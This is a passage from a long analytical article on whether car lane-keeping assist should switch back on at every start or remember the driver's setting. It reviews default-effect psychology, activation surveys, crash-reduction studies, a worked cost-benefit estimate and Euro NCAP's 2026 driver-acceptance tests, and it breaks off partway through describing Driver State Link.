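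## How starting settings change what drivers leave switched on

People tend to keep whichever option applies if they do nothing. Psychologists call this the default effect, and it is the main reason to expect more drivers to use lane keeping in a car that starts with it on. However, the best-known studies concern choices that people make once, while drivers face this choice every time they start the car.

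### Why people keep a default

In a 2003 study, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared how many people had agreed to be organ donors in countries where they had to opt in and countries where they had to opt out. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) report in *When and why defaults influence decisions* that nearly everyone was signed up in the opt-out countries, compared with only a small minority in the opt-in countries. The countries differed in other ways too, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the default.

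Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results with a total of 73,675 participants. Each set compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out. Where the choice was a simple yes or no, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average. But the results varied widely. Forty-six of the 58 sets showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the reverse, so the average can't be used to predict the size of the effect for lane keeping.

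The researchers describe three reasons why defaults hold:

- **Ease.** Keeping the default takes no effort.
- **Endorsement.** People read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it.
- **Endowment.** People treat the default as the status quo and judge any change against it.

Defaults had stronger effects when people saw them as a recommendation (endorsement) or as something they already had (endowment). No similar result was reported for ease, the effort people save by keeping the default. This matters here because the most obvious effect of a reset is that keeping a feature off takes more work.

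A driver may take "on" as the carmaker's endorsement of a driver-assistance feature, but may also have read the opposite advice elsewhere. Autocar, a British car magazine, quotes Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, on a "worrying trend" of media and social channels encouraging drivers to turn the features off.

*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found across four experiments and four pilots that a default had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. A driver about to pull out of a parking space has only a few seconds to decide, but one who has been annoyed by lane keeping for a month has had plenty of time to make up their mind, so the default probably influences them much less.

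### A default that returns at every start

A car that remembers its settings also has a default, which the factory chooses and which lasts until the owner changes it. If the owner switches a feature off, one press keeps it off at later starts, and owners tend to leave it off through the same inertia that previously kept it on. In a car that resets to on, the same press lasts only until the next start, when the original default returns.

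Switching lane keeping back on at every start changes which drivers leave it on. If switching it off takes three seconds, an owner who does it at 1,000 starts spends 50 minutes on it, compared with three seconds in a car that remembers the setting. Someone who only mildly dislikes lane keeping may switch it off once, but won't do so every day. A reset should therefore lead these drivers to leave it on, while drivers who hate it will still switch it off every day.

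A default that drivers take as a recommendation probably becomes less persuasive with repetition. An owner who has switched a feature off 200 times is unlikely to be swayed by finding it on again the next morning, especially if they know that the law requires the car to switch it back on.

Repetition also makes pressing the button a habit. The owner fastens the seat belt, starts the car and holds down the button, eventually without thinking about it. Drivers then lose the chance to reconsider that the reset gives them at each start. A driver who formed the habit on village lanes will also switch lane keeping off before a three-hour motorway trip at night, when they might have wanted it. This is similar to Norman's slip on the way to the fish store, where the driver followed a familiar routine instead of the plan.

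Habits depend on a stable cue, so they fail when something interrupts the routine, such as a phone call or a child's lost shoe. The driver then forgets to switch lane keeping off and is surprised when it tugs at the steering wheel. It is also harder to make a habit of switching it off when that takes several menu pages. Some owners avoid the repetition by fitting devices that restore their chosen settings.

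### A lane-keeping system that started off

The clearest contrast between starting policies comes from telephone interviews in early 2009. *Volvo and Infiniti drivers' experiences with select crash avoidance technologies* (Braitman, McCartt and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with 865 owners, 485 of whom drove Infinitis. Some of the Infinitis had lane departure prevention, an early form of lane keeping assist, which was off at every start until the driver switched it on.

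*Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers* (Eby, Molnar and colleagues, 2016) reports that of 184 owners with the prevention system, only 15% always had it on, 22% never used it, and 22% did not know they had it. Of 301 owners whose cars only gave a warning, 69% said they always used the system. The two groups add up to 485, so both were probably Infiniti owners, which would rule out a difference between brands.

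The two systems also worked differently, as the warning system only beeped while the prevention system could also pull the car back. The owners may have differed too, since 19% of the prevention group were 61 or older, compared with 10% of the warning group. All of them were early adopters describing their own behaviour.

The difference between the two types of system doesn't explain the result very well, however, because owners who had tried the prevention system liked it better, even though it was used less. Among them, 15% found its interventions annoying and 10% reported false or unnecessary warnings. In the warning-only group, 41% found the system annoying and 47% reported erroneous warnings. People who tried the prevention system had chosen to switch it on, which should make their opinions more favorable, but later counts support the same conclusion. In cars that remember the setting,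 drivers keep systems that steer or brake switched on more often than systems that only warn.

The system's being off at every start probably explains only part of the 22% who did not know about it. Owners have few chances to discover a feature that never switches itself on, but they are often unaware of features with other starting settings too. Many owners in the survey by Mohammad and colleagues did not know that their car had lane keeping. *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) cites a Dutch survey in which between 65% and 83% of owners were unaware of driver-assistance features on their cars.

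Braitman and colleagues concluded that drivers use a system less often if they have to activate it for each trip. This is good evidence against resetting a safety feature to off at every start. It is weak evidence on whether resetting to on works better than remembering the driver's last setting, because the warning system that most owners always used did not need switching on for each trip and could have worked either way.

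### What happens when the car remembers

In General Motors cars from model year 2013, the influence of the default setting faded over time. Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*, collected data wirelessly from 1,958 cars for about a year, with their owners' consent. Lane departure warning was on when the cars left the factory, and each car then kept whatever setting its driver chose.

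Overall, the warning was on for about half of the driving time. In the Chevrolet Equinox, the share of trips with it off rose from 38% to 78% over the first 10,850 miles and then levelled out. That share rose from 20% to 38% in one Cadillac model and from 32% to 40% in another. A factory default can therefore lose much of its effect within a year if drivers dislike the feature.

The Equinox could only warn drivers with beeps, while Cadillac owners could choose a vibrating seat instead and used it for about 90% of their driving. Drivers kept the warning switched on 64% of the time with the vibrating seat, compared with 32% with beeps. Chevrolet and Cadillac owners may differ in other ways, but nearly all Cadillac owners preferred vibration when given the choice.

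Two later studies checked the settings of cars that owners had brought in for service. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018), in *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, found lane systems on in 51% of 983 cars from nine manufacturers in 2016. Front crash prevention was on in 93% and blind-spot monitoring in 99%. Owners had left most optional settings as the factory had set them, with lane systems the main exception. Owners who had switched lane systems off were more likely to call the warnings distracting and unnecessary.

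The figures were very different by 2023. *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports that lane systems were on in 87% of 2,384 cars at ten dealerships around Washington, DC. All the systems kept their settings between drives. Many of the cars were Mazdas and Volvos, whose owners rarely switch the systems off (99% and 93% were on). Among the other four brands, about 73% were on, ranging from 56% for Kia to 78% for Ford.

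| Study | Starting policy | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braitman and colleagues, 2009, prevention | Reset-to-off | Owners who say it is always on | 15% |
| Braitman and colleagues, 2009, warning only | No need to switch on for each trip | Owners who say it is always on | 69% |
| Flannagan and colleagues, 2013–14 | Remembered, on from the factory | Share of driving time | 50% |
| Reagan and colleagues, 2016 | Presumably remembered | Cars in for service | 51% |
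| Cox and colleagues, 2023 | Remembered | Cars in for service | 87% |

The rise from 51% to 87% happened without a reset. Cox and colleagues credit better design. In 2016, 44% of the cars had a system that could steer or brake, compared with 99% in 2023, and most of the manufacturers in the later study had replaced beeps with a vibrating steering wheel. Hyundai and Kia, which still mainly used sound, had the highest proportions of lane systems switched off. Some of the rise comes from the different mix of brands, but use also rose among Ford, Honda and Volvo cars.

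Drivers also left lane systems on more often when switching them off took more effort. The systems were on in 93% of cars that required going through a menu and 81% of those with a simple button. After adjustment for brand, age, mileage and other factors, a system with a menu control was 15% more likely to be on than one with a button. A carmaker can therefore make a system slightly harder to switch off and still keep the owner's setting afterwards.

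A warning-only setting may also keep some drivers from turning off the whole lane system. On Fords, 22% of drivers had switched the system off completely, but 42% had kept the warning and switched off only the steering correction.

### The missing count for cars that reset

Service checks cannot measure how drivers use a feature that resets to on, because the inspector has to switch the car on to read the setting, and that turns the feature on. Cox and colleagues left out such systems for this reason. A carmaker could easily use data from connected cars, as General Motors did for its warning system, to count how often drivers switch the feature off after a start. Published counts of this kind are hard to find.

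The closest thing to a natural comparison is between two groups of Mazda cars. Some had a button that switched the lane system off until the driver switched it on again. Others had a remembered setting in a menu, plus a button that switched off several assistance features only until the next start. The lane system was on in 99% of the first group and in all 254 cars of the second. So few cars had the system off under either design that a difference could hardly have appeared. In the second group, the inspectors recorded the menu setting, so an owner who pressed the temporary button at every start would still have counted as having the system on.

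Speed warnings give better evidence on defaults, though again only for factory settings and not for resets. According to a 2017 Mazda manual, the car leaves the factory with the speed-limit display on and the warning off. Cox and colleagues found 77% of the Mazdas set this way and only 22% with a visual warning on. Honda switches the visual warning on at the factory in at least some models, and 78% of Hondas had it on. Audible warnings were on in 14% of the 763 cars that offered them, but nearly all of the 763 were Volvos and Mazdas. The sound was on in 16 of the 19 Hyundais and Kias with the option.

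The same researchers suggest that American carmakers could increase the use of speed warnings by copying the European reset. The proposal is reasonable, but their data include no cars with that reset, so they could not test it.

Speed assistance has switched back on at every start in all new cars in Europe since July 2024, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026), but measured rates of use are not available there either. The closest figure is still from the January 2025 Which? survey, in which 46% of British car owners said they turned speed assistance off at least some of the time.

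How much that lowers use depends on how often those drivers do it. If a share *d* of drivers ever switch a feature off, and they do so at a share *p* of their starts, then:

*activation rate under reset-to-on = 1 − d × p*

In the same survey, *d* was 42% for lane keeping. The activation rate depends almost entirely on *p*:

| How often these drivers switch lane keeping off | Trips with it on |
|---|---|
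| At every start | 58% |
| At half of starts | 79% |
| At one start in ten | 96% |

The calculation assumes that all drivers make the same number of trips and that every car resets, which was not true of the cars in the survey. It also treats *d* as fixed, although some people would be more likely to switch lane keeping off if they had to do it only once. Still, it shows why we can conclude so little from the surveys. At the top of the table, the reset is a nuisance that doesn't keep the feature on for drivers who dislike it, while at the bottom it keeps lane keeping on for nearly everyone.

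*Examining the Effectiveness of Lane Departure Warning and Lane Keep Assist*, from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, describes a planned study of about 50 drivers in Virginia, who will explain why they turn lane warnings off and rate how difficult that is. The researchers will vary the type and timing of the warning, but not what the system does at the next start.

### What recent surveys measured

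British newspapers and car magazines often quote two surveys as evidence for or against driver assistance. The first comes from Thatcham Research, a British automotive risk analyst. According to Collision Repair Mag, the Centre for Economics and Business Research wrote it up and Potentia Insight questioned 1,000 British motorists. Of these, 82% felt safer in cars with driver assistance, and 39% said they did not need it themselves but were glad other drivers had it.

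In Bodyshop Magazine's *82% of drivers feel safer with ADAS*, 23% of drivers said that *some* features can be distracting, irritating or intrusive. Autocar's *The end of bings and bongs?* reports that almost a quarter regarded "the features" that way, which is a much broader complaint. A driver who likes automatic braking but can't stand lane keeping would agree with the first wording but not the second. The figure measures irritation, not how many drivers switch features off.

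In the same survey, 55% of drivers said the technology had helped them avoid a crash in the past year. Far fewer than half of drivers crash in a typical year, so most of these people were probably thinking of a timely warning rather than a crash that would otherwise have happened.

In the second survey, from summer 2026, the polling company Censuswide questioned 1,350 UK motorists for Dick Lovett, a British car dealer group, according to Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026). The "one in five" in the headline refers to automatic emergency braking, which 21.3% said they disable. Nearly 18% avoid lane keeping.

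It is hard to believe that more respondents keep emergency braking off than lane keeping. In the American service checks, drivers left emergency braking on far more often than lane systems in 2016, and still somewhat more often in 2023. Recent cars built to EU rules also turn emergency braking back on at each start and require several actions to switch it off. Some respondents may have confused the two systems or reported something they had done only once.

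Other British surveys give higher numbers because they count any feature. Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend* reports that 54% of drivers in the January 2025 survey turned off at least one of five main features. The road-safety charity Brake's *research finds drivers are switching off vital safety features in their car* reports that 41% of respondents had turned off safety features, including reversing cameras and sensors, and that only 36% knew for certain which safety features their car had. Yet in Brake's March 2025 research, two-thirds of drivers wanted speed assistance, emergency braking and drowsiness detection to be mandatory on new cars. Apparently, some drivers who switch these features off in their own cars still want them in cars generally.

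International Fleet World's *Euro NCAP to get tough on ‘annoying’ ADAS tech for 2026 ratings* reports a survey of used-car dealers by the lender Startline. 80% said that driver assistance puts buyers off newer cars, but none thought buyers would tend to turn it off. Startline's chief executive, Paul Burgess, suggested that switching it off may be too much trouble, because the option is deep in a menu and the feature comes back on anyway, or that drivers may get used to it.

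### False alarms and disuse

In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used the word "disuse" for people's neglect of automation that could help them, and named false alarms as a common cause. Even an accurate system can give mostly false alarms when real danger is rare. Suppose a driver moves close to a line on purpose 1,000 times for each dangerous drift, and lane keeping catches every drift and correctly ignores 99% of the deliberate moves. The driver will still experience ten unwanted corrections for each useful one.

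Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf* describes how a warning loses credibility each time the threat fails to appear, and people respond less to the next one. A driver who gets repeated false warnings from lane keeping may ignore them without switching them off, so an activation rate can overstate how useful the warnings are. A steering correction depends less on the driver's belief in it, because the car moves unless the driver resists.

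In the General Motors data, whether drivers left a warning on seemed to depend more on how often it went off than on how often it was wrong. With lane departure warning on, the typical car gave 37 warnings per 100 miles, or about 4,000 over the first 10,850 miles. The urgent collision alert sounded only about once per 100 miles at its most sensitive setting. Only about a fifth of collision alerts came when the vehicle ahead was slowing down or had stopped, and the rest usually required little or no reaction from the driver. Even so, drivers kept the collision system on 91% of the time, compared with 50% for the lane warning. They seem to tolerate an alarm that is often unnecessary if it is rare and the danger is obvious.

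Eby and colleagues cite simulator studies of collision warnings in which older drivers were more forgiving of a false alarm when they knew what had triggered it. Similarly, a driver who sees the parked van and understands that the car reacted to the centre line may be less annoyed by the tug than one who doesn't know what caused it.

Burgess's second explanation, that annoyance fades, has some support. After the first few thousand miles, many General Motors drivers tried setting their collision alerts to come later, then tended to return to the earliest timing, which was the factory setting. The alerts also became less frequent, perhaps because drivers learned what triggered them.

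Lane warnings did not follow this pattern. They became more frequent as mileage increased, whether or not the driver could hear them, and the share of trips with the warning off leveled off but did not fall. Reagan and colleagues likewise found lower use in cars with higher mileage. The big improvement between 2016 and 2023 came with better systems, so it seems to be due more to carmakers making the systems less annoying than to drivers getting used to them.

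A remembered setting could stop drivers from getting used to lane keeping, because someone who switches it off in the first week never feels another correction. Switching it back on at every start gives drivers more experience of it, including after a software update has made it gentler, but also more unwanted corrections if it hasn't improved. Whether the extra exposure leads drivers to accept lane keeping or strengthens their habit of switching it off probably depends on how well it works on the roads they use most.

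## How much safety the reset preserves

The reset prevents a crash only if the car drifts out of its lane on a trip when lane keeping is on but would otherwise have been off. Its safety value therefore depends on how many crashes lane keeping prevents when it is on, and how much more often the reset keeps it on. Researchers can roughly estimate the first number but have almost no data on the second.

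### Crash rates with and without lane keeping

The largest study, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), linked equipment records for 98 million US vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. For lane features, it counted crashes in which a single vehicle ran off the road, crossed the centre line, rolled over or hit a fixed object. It excluded head-on crashes and sideswipes because the reports do not show which car left its lane first.

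Some cars cover more distance than others, so PARTS could not simply count crashes. It compared road departures with crashes in which another driver hit the car from behind. Lane keeping cannot prevent those, so they roughly indicate how much the cars are on the road:

*reduction = 1 − (road departures ÷ rear hits, cars with the feature) ÷ (road departures ÷ rear hits, cars without it)*

If cars without lane keeping had 100 road departures for every 1,000 times they were hit from behind, and cars with it had 95, the reduction would be 5%. PARTS also adjusted for driver age, weather, speed limit and other factors. The method suits lane features less well than braking, because road departures, unlike hits from behind, happen more often on fast rural roads.

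Cars with both lane departure warning and lane keeping assist had 5.3% fewer road departures than cars with neither, and 9.2% fewer that caused moderate or worse injuries. The difference between those two figures could be due to chance. The warning alone had no clear effect. In the same study, automatic emergency braking cut the crashes it is designed to prevent by 49%. PARTS's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (2024) reports that an earlier PARTS study put the reduction from warning and lane keeping at 8%.

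A follow-up, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looks for conditions in which the systems may be less effective, but does not estimate their overall effect. Among 78,607 road departures, cars with all three lane features (warning, lane keeping and lane centring) were overrepresented when the driver was 65 or older, and on roads with three lanes or at least five. The features may work less well in these conditions, or drivers may switch them off more often.

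*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) instead measured crashes per mile, using odometer readings and police reports from 17 states. Cicchino works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The study covered Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017, and its main results are for motorways. Lane keeping was associated with 11% fewer lane-departure crashes in the Nissans and 9% fewer in the BMWs, but neither result was statistically significant.

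Cicchino also found that Rogues with both lane centring and lane keeping had 25% fewer of these crashes on motorways than Rogues with lane keeping alone. But they also had 31% fewer on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where the lane systems hardly operate, so better headlights or more careful owners may explain the difference. The same problem could affect all such comparisons.

Older studies found effects at least as large, mostly for warnings. *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (Cicchino, 2018) used data from 25 states. Cars with the warning had 18% fewer relevant crashes, but only 11% fewer after adjusting for who was driving. In Sweden, *The effectiveness of lane departure warning systems* (Sternlund and colleagues, 2017) compared Volvos of the same model and year. Its data covered 1,853 injury crashes, but only 146 of the cars had the warning and 11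 had lane keeping.

| Study | Feature | Crashes counted | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARTS, 2025 | Warning only | Single-vehicle road departures | 2% | −0.5 to 4.7% |
| | Warning and lane keeping | Single-vehicle road departures | 5.3% | 3.1 to 7.4% |
| | Warning and lane keeping | Those with moderate or worse injury | 9.2% | 5.1 to 13.2% |
| | Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Those with moderate or worse injury | 10.6% | 4.9 to 15.9% |
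| | Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Those with fatal or serious injury | 12% | 0.9 to 21.2% |
| Cicchino, 2024, Nissan | Warning and lane keeping | Single-vehicle crashes and same-direction sideswipes on motorways | 11% | −18 to 33% |
| Cicchino, 2024, BMW | Warning and lane keeping | Same | 9% | −2 to 19% |
| Cicchino, 2018 | Warning | Single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on | 11% | Statistically significant |
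| | Warning | Those with injuries | 21% | Just short of significant |
| Sternlund and colleagues, 2017 | Mostly warning | Head-on and single-vehicle injury crashes, limits of 70 to 120 km/h, no ice or snow | 53% | At least 11% |
| | Mostly warning | All head-on and single-vehicle injury crashes | 30% | At least 6% |

A second Swedish study, *Traffic Safety Benefit of A Lane Departure Warning System* (Isaksson-Hellman and Lindman, 2018), found 30% fewer run-off-road crashes in insurance claims for Volvos with the warning. It used an 80% interval, a weaker test than the usual 95%. The Swedish figures look much better than the American ones, but they come from few cars of one brand, and the 53% figure also excludes roads where the system would work poorly, so the PARTS figures are a safer basis for a calculation.

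### Having the feature and having it on

All of these studies compare cars that have a feature with cars that do not. None of them records whether the feature was on at the time of the crash, so each result combines how well the feature works with how often drivers leave it on:

*reduction in cars with the feature = a × e*

Here *a* is the share of driving with the feature on, and *e* is the share of relevant crashes it prevents when it is on. A feature that prevents 20% of these crashes when it is on, but is on for only half of driving, will show up in the data as a 10% reduction.

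The 9.2% from PARTS therefore understates the effect of lane keeping when it is on. American service checks found lane systems on in 51% of cars in 2016 and 87% in 2023. Applied to the PARTS cars, these rates would give an *e* of 18% and about 11%, respectively. The calculation below assumes the feature was on for 70% of driving, which gives an *e* of 13%.

These estimates already include trips on which lane keeping was on but could not detect the lane, so the calculation does not need to subtract those trips. Yang and colleagues measured the seconds in which the driver steered lightly and the dashboard did not show that lane detection was poor. They found that only 11% of those seconds were on highways and 59% were in towns.

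### A worked example

The reset adds to safety only through the difference it makes to activation:

*net gain = e × (activation under the reset − activation with a remembered setting) − harm from surprises − harm from using menus while driving*

The example covers 100 million trips. Apart from *e*, its inputs are assumptions:

- Without lane keeping, there would be 400 crashes with moderate or worse injuries, or one per 250,000 trips.
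- Lane keeping is relevant to 80 of them. This is in line with IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, which says that lane systems could address up to 23% of fatal crashes.
- With a remembered setting, 20% of drivers keep the feature off all the time, so it is on for 80% of trips.
- Under the reset, the same drivers switch it off at half of their starts, so it is on for 90% of trips.

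| | Remembered setting | Reset-to-on |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with lane keeping on | 80% | 90% |
| Injury crashes prevented | 80 × 0.13 × 0.8 = 8.3 | 80 × 0.13 × 0.9 = 9.4 |

Before accounting for drawbacks, resetting lane keeping at every start prevents about one more injury crash per 100 million trips than remembering the driver's setting, which raises the number prevented by an eighth. The PARTS interval alone gives a range of 0.6 to 1.5 for that extra crash. By the same calculation, the rise in activation between the two service checks, which happened without a reset, would prevent 3.7 more crashes. Making lane keeping less annoying may therefore improve safety more than making it reset.

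### The cost of switching it off

Drivers take little risk by holding down a button before pulling away, but they take more if they have to look for the setting on a touchscreen while driving.

*New warning on infotainment screen distraction* (2024), published by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, describes an experiment by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and Nord University. The researchers tracked the eyes of 44 people using the touchscreen of a Peugeot 5008 while the car was moving. Participants looked at the screen for an average of 3.4 seconds to change the temperature, 10 to 11 seconds to choose music or a radio channel, and 15.7 seconds to enter an address.

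The company Scrap Car Comparison included switching off lane keeping among five tasks in a test of ten brands, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Car touchscreens driving motorists to distraction, warns study*. ETSC does not list this task. The slowest of the five, asking for directions home, took 15.21 seconds on average, so switching off lane keeping took less. These times cover the whole task, including moments when drivers would have been looking at the road.

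Screens do not seem to be getting easier to use. Lewinsky's *Touchscreen Test Finds Drivers More Distracted Than 2022* describes a test that the Swedish magazine Vi Bilägare ran in 2022 and repeated in 2026. Drivers who had learned each system beforehand took about two seconds longer to complete a set of basic tasks in 2026 than in 2022.

SINTEF says that two seconds of distraction doubles the chance of an accident. Shen, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that drivers' sideways deviation in their lane rose by 41.9% while they used a screen. Drivers are therefore more likely to need lane keeping while they are using a menu to switch it off.

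In the example, drivers switch lane keeping off on 10% of trips. Suppose that half of the time they do it on a screen while moving, that they look at the screen for 10 seconds during a 20-minute trip, and that their risk doubles for those seconds:

*extra injury crashes = 400 × 0.05 × (10 ÷ 1,200) ≈ 0.17*

That cancels about a sixth of the gain. If looking away multiplied the risk by more than about seven, using the menus would add more risk than the reset removes. A physical button eliminates almost all of this added risk, provided the driver can use it before setting off, which the Kia Sportage owner apparently could not.

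### The break-even point

The harm from surprises is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how often an unexpected correction causes a crash. As in the earlier count, suppose that the drivers who dislike lane keeping forget to switch it off on 10% of starts, and that one in ten of those trips brings an unwanted correction. These drivers make 20% of all trips, so there would be 200,000 surprises in 100 million trips.

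After subtracting the injury crashes caused by using the menus, the reset prevents about 0.87 injury crashes. That benefit would be cancelled out if one surprise in 230,000 caused an injury crash. A driver who makes 1,000 trips a year and has a surprise on ten of them would take 23,000 years to have 230,000 surprises, so no driver can tell from experience whether the true rate is higher or lower than that.

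The same costs determine how much the reset has to raise activation to be worthwhile. Each percentage point prevents about 0.1 injury crashes. If the costs stay fixed, the break-even differences are as follows:

| Surprises that cause an injury crash | Total cost, in injury crashes | Rise in activation needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 1.6 points |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 3.5 points |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1.17 | 11 points |
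| 1 in 100,000 | 2.17 | 21 points |

If drivers who dislike lane keeping switch it off at nearly every start, the reset raises its use by only one or two percentage points, and even small harms from the reset outweigh its safety benefit.

### Who switches features off, and where

The formula assumes that every trip is equally risky and that lane keeping is equally useful on all of them. But the drivers who switch it off, and the roads where they do so, may not be typical.

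The best evidence comes from speed assistance. Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007), in *Overall Field Trial Results*, report on British trials in which 79 people drove a car with the system for about six months. The system was inactive in the first and last months. In between, it held the car to the speed limit unless the driver pressed a button or pushed the accelerator to the floor. Overriding was more common among younger drivers, men and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed, and it was most common on 70 mph roads. Lai and Carsten (2012), in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation ISA deliver*, conclude that the system tended to be overridden by the drivers who would gain most from it, and on the roads where it was perhaps needed most.

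If lane keeping follows this pattern, the trips on which drivers switch it off again after a reset are the most dangerous ones, and the reset recovers less of the safety benefit than the formula predicts. But there is less reason to expect drivers who switch off lane keeping to be especially likely to drift, because hardly anyone does it in order to drift off the road, whereas people override speed assistance because they want to speed.

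The reset could prevent more crashes if drivers switch lane keeping off on roads where it helps least. If a driver switches it off for a narrow lane and takes the motorway the next day, the reset restores it for the trip on which it is most likely to help. For drivers like this, each extra point of activation prevents more crashes than average. If they would otherwise drift twice as often as other drivers on the trips where the reset turns lane keeping back on, the number of crashes prevented in the example doubles to about two.

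Lane keeping may do little for some high-risk drivers even when it is on. In the BMWs that Cicchino studied, it was associated with 16% fewer lane-departure crashes in daylight but with no clear difference in the dark. Cicchino suggests this may be because more night-time crashes involve drivers who are impaired or swerving to avoid an animal, and the system is less likely to help them.

PARTS also found that lane features prevented noticeably fewer crashes in fleet vehicles than in privately bought ones. Fleet drivers might switch the features off more often, or take over a car in which someone else has. But emergency braking was also less effective in fleet vehicles, and drivers rarely switch that off, so switching lane features off probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

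### One shortcut, several protections

A reset that annoys drivers gives them a reason to look for a quicker way to switch the systems off. In *Safety assistance systems?*, Parrott praises a button on Renaults that applies the driver's chosen assistance settings without using the touchscreen. She also complains about cars that misread speed limits, including two that read a 10 mph limit meant for roadworks vehicles as the limit on a live motorway.

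A button like this reduces the time drivers spend looking at a screen. But a driver who mainly wants to silence the speed warning may save a preset that also switches off lane keeping, and will then lose both with every press. In the formula, the loss of lane keeping would count against the reset, because with a remembered setting the driver could have switched off the speed warning once and left lane keeping on.

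The loss would be much greater if a preset also switched off automatic emergency braking, which PARTS found reduced front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55%. If these crashes are as common in the example as those lane keeping addresses, at 80 per 100 million trips, emergency braking would prevent 44 of them. Losing it on 2.4% of trips would then cancel the reset's entire gain from lane keeping. The EU's rule that emergency functions must be switched off one at a time guards against this.

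### What a direct test would need

None of these studies compares crashes in cars that reset lane keeping to on with crashes in cars that remember the setting. The closest evidence comes from the Nissan Rogue, which did the opposite and reset lane keeping to off at the start of every trip, while its warning kept the last setting. Cicchino thinks this probably made drivers use lane keeping less and made it less effective. The estimated reduction was 11% in the Rogue and 9% in the BMWs, but both estimates are too uncertain to show whether the Rogue's reset mattered.

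Crash counts alone are unlikely to show how much safety the reset preserves. In the example, 71.7 relevant injury crashes remain with a remembered setting and 70.6 with the reset, a difference of about 1.5%. Researchers would need roughly 73,000 such crashes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. PARTS, which covered nine manufacturers and 16 states, had 5,688 among cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping but no lane centring.

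Measuring the parts of the formula separately would be more practical. To estimate *e* properly, researchers need to know whether lane keeping was on when each crash happened. MITRE, which runs PARTS, has said that future studies will try to find this out, but the reports of November 2025 and August 2026 still lacked the data. Even with that data, researchers would be comparing drivers who leave the feature on with drivers who do not, and those groups may differ in other ways.

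Activation is much easier to study. Where the law allows cars either to reset the setting at each start or to remember it, a carmaker could use a software update to assign the two policies at random to connected cars of the same model. The cars could record how often drivers switch lane keeping off, whether they do so while moving, and how often they steer against a correction soon after a start. About 200 cars in each group would be enough to detect a difference between 80% and 90% activation.

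## Systems that intervene less when the driver is attentive

Many drivers who switch lane keeping off do so because it steers against them while they are watching the road. If the car intervened less at those moments, it could switch lane keeping on at every start, and few drivers would have a reason to switch it off.

Adriano Palao, who manages driver-assistance testing at Euro NCAP, wants carmakers to take this approach. In May 2026 he told Autocar that he finds lane keeping "absolutely useless" when he is in control. He said a car with good driver monitoring would detect whether he was paying attention and intervene only when required.

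Euro NCAP now gives points for systems that intervene less when the driver is attentive. Euro NCAP (2025) announced the largest revision of its ratings since 2009, partly in response to complaints about annoying warnings and intrusive interventions. From 2026, five of the 20 points for preventing lane-departure crashes depend on "driver acceptance". Those 20 points count towards the 100 for crash avoidance, one of the four parts of the new rating.

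### Limits on how the steering feels

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) awards two of the five points for driveability (how a correction feels) and three for linking lane keeping to the driver's state. Emergency lane keeping still has to be on at the start of every journey. A car cannot earn any of the five points if it corrects its path by braking the wheels on one side, or if it does not react to road edges.

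Every car must pass a torque test to earn the driveability points. A robot holds the steering wheel still while the car drifts towards a solid line at 70 km/h, and the laboratory measures the torque the robot has to resist. The laboratory repeats the test on both sides of the car, at sideways speeds from 0.2 to 0.6 m/s. The torque may not exceed 3.0 Nm, with a tolerance of 0.5 Nm.

That is about a third of the torque EU law allows, but it is not especially gentle. Park and colleagues calculated an optimum of 2.3 Nm in their simulator study.

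The car must also pass one of two further tests, both at 70 km/h or more. The first limits how fast the steering wheel may turn during a correction:

| Sideways speed (metres per second) | Maximum steering-wheel speed (degrees per second) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 40 |

At 20 degrees per second, a quarter turn of the wheel would take four and a half seconds. The limit is higher for faster drifts because they leave the car less time to respond. It applies only if the correction turns the wheel by at least five degrees.

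The alternative, the correction-path test, requires the car to be no further from the road edge two seconds after its closest approach than it was before it began to drift. A car that has drifted 1.2 m and returns at an average of 0.5 m/s moves back 1 m in that time and passes. At 0.8 m/s it moves back 1.6 m, which puts it 0.4 m beyond its original path, and it fails.

A car needs to pass only one of these two tests to earn both driveability points, so one that pulls sharply at the wheel can still earn them if it returns to a sensible position. A carmaker whose car fails can appeal, and Euro NCAP may overrule the result if it accepts that drivers will like the design. The speed threshold also means that neither test covers the town streets where the Hyundai owner felt her steering wheel spin. Euro NCAP expects cars to behave consistently at all speeds, however, and may carry out spot checks.

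### How Driver State Link works

A car that meets the driveability requirements can earn the other three points with what Euro NCAP calls Driver State Link. The car uses driver monitoring to change how readily, or how strongly, lane keeping responds:

1. **Classify the driver.** The car judges whether the driver is attentive and unimpaired, in a passing state such as distraction, or in a lasting one such as drowsiness. If it cannot tell, the driver's state counts as unknown.
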